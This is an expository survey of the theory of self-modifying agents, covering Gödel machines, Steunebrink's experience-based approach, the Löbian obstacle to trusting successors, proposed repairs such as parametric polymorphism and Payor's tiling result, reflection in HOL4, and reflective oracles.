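$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ switchprog()\}\big) > u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{scheduler()\}\big).$$

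The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, so the right side again means carrying on as before. The small $\bar{s}$ marks the state that does the evaluating, and $s$ is the state being evaluated. Both sides take their utility and reward functions from $\bar{s}$, the machine as it is now. If they took them from $s$, a rewrite could win the comparison by changing those functions.

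The word "family" is in the paper's title because the machine could search for proofs in more than one way. It could start from a candidate rewrite, such as an optimization that ordinary compilers already perform, and run both alternatives on a copy of its state until it can show which side of the inequality is larger or until time $t$ has passed. It could also derive theorems from the axioms until one matches the target, or combine the two methods.

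Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest that programmers could "gödelize" an existing program by adding a searcher and a scheduler. They call this harmless, because a computer twice as fast would make up for a searcher that uses half the processing time. But the plain program would also run twice as fast on that computer, so adding the searcher would still halve the program's speed, as in the example above. They also warn that a bad utility function would lead the machine toward a poor program.

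Part of the machinery existed by 2013, when Steunebrink described it in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system for such experiments, which lets running code inspect and change its own variables, its source code and the record of the functions it is currently executing. It uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, which Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow" in contrast to 3-Lisp's tower. On an average desktop computer of the time, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to stop and examine itself. A program could cripple itself without being able to crash the underlying system.

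Sleight provided a self-description and causal connection, but not the proofs. Steunebrink was still working on how to give the machine a description, in its own language, of what its code does. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers would work. They are usually designed to reason about facts that do not change, but this prover is part of the program it reasons about, and running it changes that program's state. Löb's theorem was another possible obstacle.

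### From proof to experience

Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was hedging his bets by also working on a second approach. AERA, a system he developed with Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and others, starts from a small "seed" program and builds models of its experience. Its developers called the approach bounded recursive self-improvement because the system improves itself only within limits they set. They demonstrated a prototype that learned, by observing people, to hold a real-time dialogue using speech and gestures.

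By 2016 Steunebrink had become openly critical of relying on proofs. A project description in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, lists three objections. Proofs rest on idealized assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely. Proof-based systems lose trust in their successors because of Löb's theorem. And finding a worthwhile change that the machine can prove beneficial takes either great foresight or an impossibly large search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), a paper by Steunebrink and colleagues, adds that research on self-improvement usually starts with a candidate change and neglects how a system would come up with one.

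Their alternative is experience-based AI, or EXPAI. Such a system makes many small, reversible changes that add to what it already has. It tries each change provisionally instead of reasoning about it beforehand. The change gains influence if experience supports it and is dropped if experience counts against it. Human teachers test the system as it grows and decide whether to continue, repeat a lesson or redesign the system.

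This avoids the need for complete axioms, and a small change is easier to undo than a new program. But a bad change can do harm before the evidence against it appears, and restoring the old code cannot undo some kinds of harm. Good behaviour during teaching also does not guarantee good behaviour in situations the teachers never thought of. A set of lessons can be as incomplete as a set of axioms, so a form of Steunebrink's first objection to proofs applies here too.

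### The name without the proof

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 are named after the Gödel machine, but they generally replace its proof with other evidence. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen versions, all coding agents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin version relies on benchmark scores. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test because formal proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems whose evaluations are noisy.

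*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an abstract self-improving program and proves it equivalent to a Gödel machine once someone outside the program supplies axioms and a utility function. This is a mathematical result, not a working system. A 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, still describes the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement and calls the work on implementing it an "endeavor". Nobody appears to have published a full implementation since.

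Weak theorem provers explain this less convincingly than they did in 2013, since language models can now write proofs like those that Amin's gate checks. But a Gödel machine needs a proof about all its future rewards, so its axioms must describe its environment well enough to support one. Such axioms are easy to write for a puzzle or a board game. For an agent that deals with people, software and markets, nobody knows how to write axioms that are both true and strong enough to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile. Putting a language model at the centre of the agent makes the proof even harder, because nobody has a practical way to prove that one set of weights will earn more reward than another.

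## Why a proof-based agent struggles to trust its successor

A Gödel machine might be unable to approve a successor that works the way it does, even if its axioms about its environment are true and complete. The reason is Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share some desirable property and that build further successors with the same property.

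### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Through Gödel's coding, $T$ can also express this claim in its own language, as a sentence $\Box\varphi$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem in this form:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

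Anyone who relies on $T$ believes "if $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $\varphi$" for every sentence $\varphi$. But by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for sentences that it proves anyway. For example, if $T$ proved that the provability of Goldbach's conjecture in $T$ implies the conjecture, then $T$ would also prove the conjecture itself.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi$, because it can verify the proof.
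- (b) $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \chi) \rightarrow (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\chi)$, because two proofs can be joined into one.
- (c) $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$, which is fact (a) expressed inside $T$.

It also uses a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences supplies one. Now assume $T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)$. Then $T$ proves each of these lines:

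1. $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the choice of $\psi$.
2. $\Box(\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi))$, from line 1 by (a).
3. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, from line 2 by (b).
4. $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, from line 3 by (b).
5. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, by (c).
6. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, from lines 4 and 5.
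7. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. $\psi$, from lines 1 and 7.
9. $\Box\psi$, from line 8 by (a).
10. $\varphi$, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument up to line 6 works for any $\varphi$ and shows that a proof of $\psi$ would yield a proof of $\varphi$. Line 7 uses the assumption to get from "$\varphi$ is provable" to "$\varphi$". Line 7 is also what $\psi$ expresses, so $T$ has proved $\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows. If $\varphi$ is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second theorem, since "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent.

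The logician Martin Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Any such sentence $H$ automatically satisfies the condition $\Box H \rightarrow H$, so $T$ proves $H$.

The argument doesn't involve numbers, so it can also be applied to knowledge and belief, as Ahrenbach (2024) does in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. In the case of knowledge, $\Box\varphi$ means "the agent knows $\varphi$". The most widely used logic of knowledge, S5, has counterparts of facts (a) to (c) and an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including false ones. The usual logic of belief fails too, although it requires only that beliefs be consistent. Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker axioms. Philosophers can choose such axioms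 when they model human belief, but the designer of a theorem-proving agent has less freedom, because facts (a) to (c) hold for provability in any standard system with enough arithmetic.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

In the simplest version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent has a goal $G$ and a theory $T$, and it performs an action only if $T$ proves that the action achieves $G$. Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse, and its goal is to keep the temperature below 40 degrees. It is considering handing over to a faster controller that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. For each action available to the controller, let $b$ be the statement that the controller performs it.

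1. The agent may install the controller only if $T$ proves that doing so achieves $G$.
2. By examining the controller's code, $T$ proves that it acts only on proofs: for every $b$, $\; b \rightarrow \Box(b \rightarrow G)$.
3. The agent needs $T$ to prove that the controller's actions really do achieve the goal: for every $b$, $\; b \rightarrow G$. It cannot go through the actions one at a time, because it does not know which the controller will choose.
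4. The natural way to get from line 2 to line 3 is to use the principle that what $T$ proves is true: for every $b$, $\; \Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves line 4 only if it already proves $b \rightarrow G$ for every $b$.

"Every $b$" includes turning on all the heaters in July. If $T$ proved that this action achieves $G$, the controller could find the same proof and would be free to overheat the greenhouse. A sound $T$ does not prove this, so the agent cannot use line 4 and rejects the controller, even though it has found no fault in the controller, which reasons exactly as the agent does.

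The obstacle applies to proofs that do not exist yet. If the controller submitted a finished proof before each action, the agent could check it and repeat the argument in $T$. Amin's gate handles proposed changes this way. But the old agent then has to stay in charge of the new one, and the old agent's speed limits how fast the new one can act.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) finds the same gap in an expected-utility model. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent's state after acting counts as part of the action, so keeping its code unchanged needs the same kind of justification as rewriting it. If the agent uses a standard theory, it cannot justify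 either choice by arguing that its later proofs will be correct.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, Gödel machines face two versions of this problem. First, a Gödel machine cannot verify a successor that uses the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory consistent. Second, it has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing its search. If its theory were inconsistent, continuing might lead it to "prove" anything, and it might by luck adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is better. The solver in the previous section's worked example avoids both difficulties. It deletes the searcher, so there are no later proofs to trust, and its axioms imply that no later rewrite could do better, whatever the old searcher might accept.

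### Putting a task off for ever

Designers could try adding the missing principle to $T$ as an axiom, but by Löb's theorem the new system would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate what goes wrong with an example that uses very little logic.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

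Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Each version relies on the next version's reasoning, which relies on the version after that, and no version ever has to act. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox. A repair that lets agents trust their successors must avoid bringing the paradox back, and they note that a system based on probabilities, designed partly to avoid the obstacle, had almost the same fault.

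### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to give each successor a weaker theory. If $T_0$ is ZFC, and each $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true, then an agent using $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that this allows only seven rewrites before the agents reach $T_0$. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because the levels are then ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

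The successors also lose real mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras at once. PA with added axioms stating that its theorems are true can prove the general result. If an agent using this stronger system hands over to a successor that uses plain PA, the successor can't prove the general result, even though it is true.

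**Parametric polymorphism.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a way for every agent in the chain to use the same theory. They add a symbol $\kappa$ to the language, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and a new axiom for each sentence $\varphi$:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi[\kappa - 1]\big).$$

Here $\Box$ means provability in the enlarged theory, and $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. Suppose the greenhouse agent's goal is to keep the temperature below 40 degrees for $\kappa$ days, and it hands over to the controller tomorrow. The controller will act only on a proof that its action keeps the greenhouse safe for $\kappa$ days. If $\kappa$ is positive, the agent can conclude that the greenhouse will be safe for $\kappa - 1$ days after the handover. Adding the day before the handover gives $\kappa$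 days, so the agent can approve the controller.

The new axioms are true whatever whole number $\kappa$ stands for. If $\kappa$ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then so is everything the theory proves, which is what the axioms require when $\kappa$ is $n + 1$. Since $\kappa$ can be any whole number, a person outside the system can conclude that the greenhouse is safe for any number of days.

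According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always tile, so the chain doesn't have to stop with an agent that works out that $\kappa$ has run out. But $\kappa$ does not correspond to anything in the agent's world, so it is hard to say what the agent believes when it accepts these axioms. The agent must also express its goal in terms of a countdown.

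**An infinite descending sequence.** The levels could run upward forever instead of down to $T_0$, with each $T_n$ including the axiom that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true. This fails if every level has the axiom unconditionally. $T_0$ could then show that raising every index by one turns any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$, and it would therefore prove its own soundness.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step by attaching a condition $\psi(n)$ to the axiom: the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can verify the condition for any particular $n$ by decoding the number, but it cannot prove the condition for all $n$, which would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Their theories are consistent, but they prove some falsehoods, such as that ZFC is inconsistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*,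 reports a better version, worked out with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013:

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \mathrm{Cons}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents an argument that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

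To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number $n$ then encodes a contradiction, so the condition fails at $n$ and $T_n$ adds nothing to PA. $T_{n-1}$ is then PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, $T_{n-2}$ is one step stronger, and so on up to $T_0$. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then $T_0$ is consistent. Now suppose that $T_0$ is inconsistent. ZFC could verify this and deduce its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too. The other theories must then also be consistent, because a theory that proves the consistency of an inconsistent successor contradicts itself.

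Each agent in this sequence can prove only that the next theory is consistent, which is weaker than proving that all its theorems are true. Consistency is enough for goals whose failure would show up at a definite time, such as "do not destroy the world". If the next theory proved a false claim of this kind, the claim would fail at some definite time. The theory could also prove what happened at that time, so it would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to rewards that count for less the later they arrive. The rewards remaining after any given time can add only a limited amount, so an agent can express a comparison of two totals as a claim about every finite stretch of time.

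The restriction excludes goals such as "the button gets pressed eventually", whose failure never shows up at any particular time and which an agent can put off for ever. The agents lose some theorems from one level to the next, but from some point on their theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

A related result limits how far anyone could strengthen this repair. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. 2-consistency is a stricter condition than ordinary consistency. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) ask whether such sequences exist if their definitions can go beyond what a program can list, and find that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

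### A program that accepts chocolate

The 2017 forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the pseudonymous cousin_it, describes a toy problem that makes acceptance rules easier to compare. A program X may receive either of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a program Y, whose source code it is shown, as its successor. X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts does too, every successor they accept does too, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

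Each rule in the table belongs to a program that always answers yes to chocolate.

| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | X wins but allows no change |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | X wins but rejects even a renamed variable |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | X wins but meets the Löbian obstacle |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | X accepts every program, including losers |
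| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | X wins, provided PA is sound |

The fourth rule comes from an earlier success with Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot, a program that can read its opponent's code, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "both programs cooperate" when FairBot plays a copy of itself. PA proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, because each FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $\varphi$, so both programs cooperate. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this kind of argument in Lean.

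The same reasoning does harm when applied to successors. Let $S$ be the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and suppose PA proves $S$. Then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and $S$ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $S$ for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

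The last rule avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y only if PA proves that, for every $n$, if X cannot lose within $n$ steps, then neither can Y. If X accepts Y and cannot lose within $n$ steps, PA can conclude from this only that Y cannot lose within $n - 1$ steps. The rule requires $n$ steps, so the Löbian argument fails. X itself cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, Y cannot either, so X cannot lose in two steps. Repeating this argument shows that X cannot lose in any number of steps.

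### Payor's solution

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) solves the problem by changing what the program has to prove. Payor first calls a program good if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it accepts chocolate throughout. Suppose Bot accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor Y only if its theory proves that Y is good. To accept itself, Bot would need a proof that

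$$\text{for every } Y, \quad \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \rightarrow \mathrm{good}(Y).$$

If Y refuses chocolate, $\mathrm{good}(Y)$ is plainly false, so the formula means that the theory does not prove a falsehood. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

Payor then defines a new property, written here as $\mathrm{good}^*$. A program has it if the program accepts chocolate and every successor Y that it accepts satisfies $\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$. The successor need only be *provably* good in the new sense. NewBot accepts chocolate, and accepts Y only if $\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$. To accept itself, it needs a proof that

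$$\text{for every } Y, \quad \Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y).$$

Both sides are identical, so the proof is trivial and NewBot accepts itself. It also accepts every program that Bot accepts.

NewBot knows that each successor it accepts will require a proof about the next one, but it does not prove that these proofs are correct. Someone outside has to supply that assurance. If the theory is sound, NewBot's successor has the new property, so the successor accepts chocolate and requires the same kind of proof about its own successor. The same argument then applies to each later successor.

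Payor calls the solution brittle and says the idea is not new. NewBot rejects a program that accepts Y whenever the program can prove that a proof of $\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$ exists. A person who trusted the theory would see no harm in this program. But to accept it, NewBot would have to infer that a statement is provable from a proof that it is provable, which again requires NewBot to trust its own theory. Payor suspects that the trouble comes from using a proof of fixed length to justify trusting proofs of every length. A program could safely trust proofs up to some limit, but this solution provides no way to do that.

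One commenter on the post objected that an equation like the one defining $\mathrm{good}^*$ usually has many solutions, so NewBot might trust an exact copy of itself but reject a variant that uses another solution. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. Another commenter asked whether probabilities could replace certainty if the risk of failure shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next. For example, if each generation has a 1 percent risk of failure, a chain of 100 generations has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding failure. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with each generation, even an endless chain has about a 98 percent chance. Payor agreed that realistic systems may need this kind of guarantee, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities.

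The toy problem is also easier because every program must accept chocolate as soon as someone offers it. Suppose instead that one program in the chain must press a button, and that a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. Consider a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. The sentence "this program is good" is then true exactly when it is provable, which makes it a Henkin sentence. Löb's theorem shows that it is provable, so the program counts as good even though neither it nor its copies ever press the button.

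### Reflection in a working theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implement some of these ideas in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their code proves theorems of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable in HOL, then $\varphi$". HOL cannot prove this about itself in general, so they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations of set theory, and set theorists commonly study what follows from assuming it exists.

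The method distinguishes two copies of the logic. "Inner" HOL is a description of the logic written within "outer" HOL, where the proofs take place. Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar use the large cardinal to build a model in which the inner version of a sentence is true exactly when the outer version is. If $\varphi$ is provable in inner HOL, it is therefore true in that model and holds in outer HOL. Automating this took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

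The paper's main example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. A cautious design would require a proof that the new version is safe and forbid any change to the replacement mechanism. The paper's design also allows the mechanism to change. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$ mean that version $v$, along with any versions it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. Let $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ be the assumption that there are $t$ inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. A new version $v$ must come with a proof that, for every $t$, $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ implies $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$. The existence of this proof makes it possible to conclude in outer HOL that $\mathrm{LCA}(t+1)$ implies $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$.

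This requires one extra cardinal. But the original system is safe for $t + 1$ updates if the version it installs is safe for the remaining $t$, so the extra update offsets the extra cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism. It works like the countdown with $\kappa$, and one can repeat the argument at every update. One must still assume $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ for every $t$, which follows if a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinity, exists.

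*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, says the exercise was useful because theory alone might have given a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's type variables, which let one definition cover many types of object. Fallenstein and Kumar used the operating system only as an example and left building a self-modifying, self-verifying system for later work.

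### Whether the obstacle matters

Some critics argue that the obstacle rests on a mistaken idea of trust. An agent that acts on proofs in a formal system already believes, outside that system, that its theorems are true of the world. We shouldn't expect the system to prove this belief, because it is about how the symbols relate to the world. The agent can hold the same belief about another agent's proofs in the same system, and the obstacle disappears.

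Defenders of the original analysis reply that the belief must affect what the agent does. If designers leave its rule for acting unchanged, the agent still waits for a proof it cannot find. If they add the belief to $T$ as axioms, they get a stronger theory $T'$, which lets the agent approve successors that use $T$ but not successors that use $T'$. The critics answer that the parent needs only the successor's proofs in $T$, whatever else the successor believes. That works for an assistant whose whole job is to produce such proofs. A successor that takes over completely must also approve its own successors, and if it has only $T$, it meets the obstacle at the next step. The critics are right that trust has to come from outside the system, and Payor's solution relies on this. But Payor also had to change the rule for accepting successors, which the critics' argument leaves unchanged.

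Nik Weaver tried a formal version of a similar idea in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver adds to PA a notion of "assertible" statements that follows weaker logical rules than truth does, and shows that the resulting systems can verify their own soundness in a restricted sense. Weaver notes that delegation remains harder than approving a single action, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. In practice, this might mean letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its source code.

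It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters for agents that do not act on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares think that even these agents would use formal logic to reason about source code when they need very high confidence. An agent that makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious error, should expect about a thousand serious errors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the positive results cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as agents that accept any action above a threshold.

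A designer could also avoid the obstacle by keeping the top level of the system fixed and letting only the lower levels improve. Abram Demski doubts that this is safe for systems whose algorithms nobody understands. Even with a fixed learning procedure, training might produce a component with its own aims, including aims about self-improvement.

Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that the solutions look less contrived. He also considers maximizing expected value a better description of how agents act, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof of safety for each action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how agents cooperate. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not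 apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, so the paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

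## Agents that must predict their own decisions

An agent that plans ahead has to form expectations about its own later choices, and those expectations can change the choices. A weather forecaster does not have this problem, because the forecast does not affect the weather. The extreme case is a program that obtains a prediction of its own output and does the opposite.

Suppose a procedure called `predict` could take any program that outputs 0 or 1 and return that program's output. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer write a program, Contrary, that passes its own source code to `predict` and outputs the opposite of the answer. Either answer is therefore wrong, so no such procedure exists. If `predict` worked by running Contrary, Contrary would call `predict` again, and neither would ever finish.

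The paradox depends on Contrary having access to the prediction. If `predict` is a faulty program that always returns 0, anyone can tell that Contrary will output 1, as long as they don't give Contrary their own prediction.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary competition. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and copies of each other's source code. If the first player is certain to choose heads, the second can work this out and choose tails. But the first can work that out too, and would then choose tails. No pair of definite choices is possible if both players predict correctly and play to win.

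Game theory normally deals with this by letting players randomize. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player should choose heads half the time. But game theory treats players as special objects that someone has to list separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted agents that could reason about themselves and other agents as ordinary parts of their environment.

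### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It cannot in general predict programs that use it, so two players who both had one could not rely on it to predict each other. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

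These programs can toss coins, so their outputs may be random. A query consists of a program $M$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether the chance that $M$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$. Write $m$ for that chance, and suppose that $M$ is certain to stop with either 0 or 1. The oracle $O$ is reflective if it follows these rules for every such query:

- If $m > p$, it always answers 1, meaning yes.
- If $m < p$, it always answers 0, meaning no.
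- If $m = p$, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Suppose Contrary queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the oracle answers 1. Then Contrary outputs 1 with chance $1 - q$.

1. If $1 - q > \tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer 1. Then $q = 1$ and $1 - q = 0$, a contradiction.
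2. If $1 - q < \tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer 0. Then $q = 0$ and $1 - q = 1$, also a contradiction.
3. So $1 - q = \tfrac12$. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering 1 half the time makes everything consistent.

Every reflective oracle has to answer 1 to this query with probability one half, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The same argument works for other thresholds. If Contrary asks about a threshold of 0.3, it has to output 1 exactly 30 percent of the time.

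Separate calls to the oracle are statistically independent, so an observer who asks it Contrary's question beforehand can't tell which answer Contrary will get. The observer can know the exact probability of each of Contrary's possible outputs and still guess the actual output no better than chance.

If a program outputs whatever the oracle answers, the oracle can consistently always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time, because the program makes any of these predictions come true. Two reflective oracles can therefore disagree about this program and both be right.

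Fallenstein and colleagues build a decision-maker from one query. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$ lie between 0 and 1. An auxiliary program models what would happen after each action and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}.$$

The auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than one half and takes the answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, as its action. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. The probability is then 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

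The environment can contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent makes only one call to the oracle, so they do not simulate one another forever. Their choices always form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Contrary's case shows why randomizing at the threshold is enough. If $q$ is below one half, Contrary usually outputs 1, so the oracle's right answer is always 1. If $q$ is above one half, the right answer is always 0. At exactly one half, any mixture of the two is allowed. A graph of the right answer against $q$ therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at one half and continues along the bottom. The oracle is consistent where the right answer equals $q$, which is where the graph crosses the diagonal, halfway down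 the drop. If ties required a definite answer, the graph would have a gap at one half and would never meet the diagonal.

A general result, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, extends this argument to many quantities at once. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a complete list of numbers, with an answer probability for every query and an output probability for every program. For any such list, they define a set of acceptable corrections. The corrected answers must fit the listed output probabilities, and each program's corrected probability must follow from the first step of its computation. The theorem has three main conditions:

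- Every list has at least one acceptable correction.
- Any blend of two acceptable corrections is acceptable.
- If a series of lists and a series of their corrections each approach a limit, the second limit is an acceptable correction of the first.

Some list is then an acceptable correction of itself, and its answer probabilities describe a reflective oracle.

### What an oracle costs to compute

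The proof does not provide a way to find the oracle, but there is a way to find its answers to a limited set of questions. Suppose there are $n$ queries, and the programs they concern consult the oracle only about those queries, with each program doing so at most $B$ times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a game with $n(2B + 1)$ players, each with two options. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game gives the oracle's answers. Contrary needs a game with three players, while ten queries about programs that each make up to five calls need 110. No known general method for finding equilibria stays fast as games grow.

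No program can compute a reflective oracle for all queries. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 0.1. A new version of Contrary could then use that program to estimate the chance that the oracle answers 1 to the question about this new version, and output 0 if the estimate is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The new version tosses no coins, so its output is definite and the oracle must predict it correctly. But it always outputs the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so no program can calculate the probabilities that accurately for all queries.

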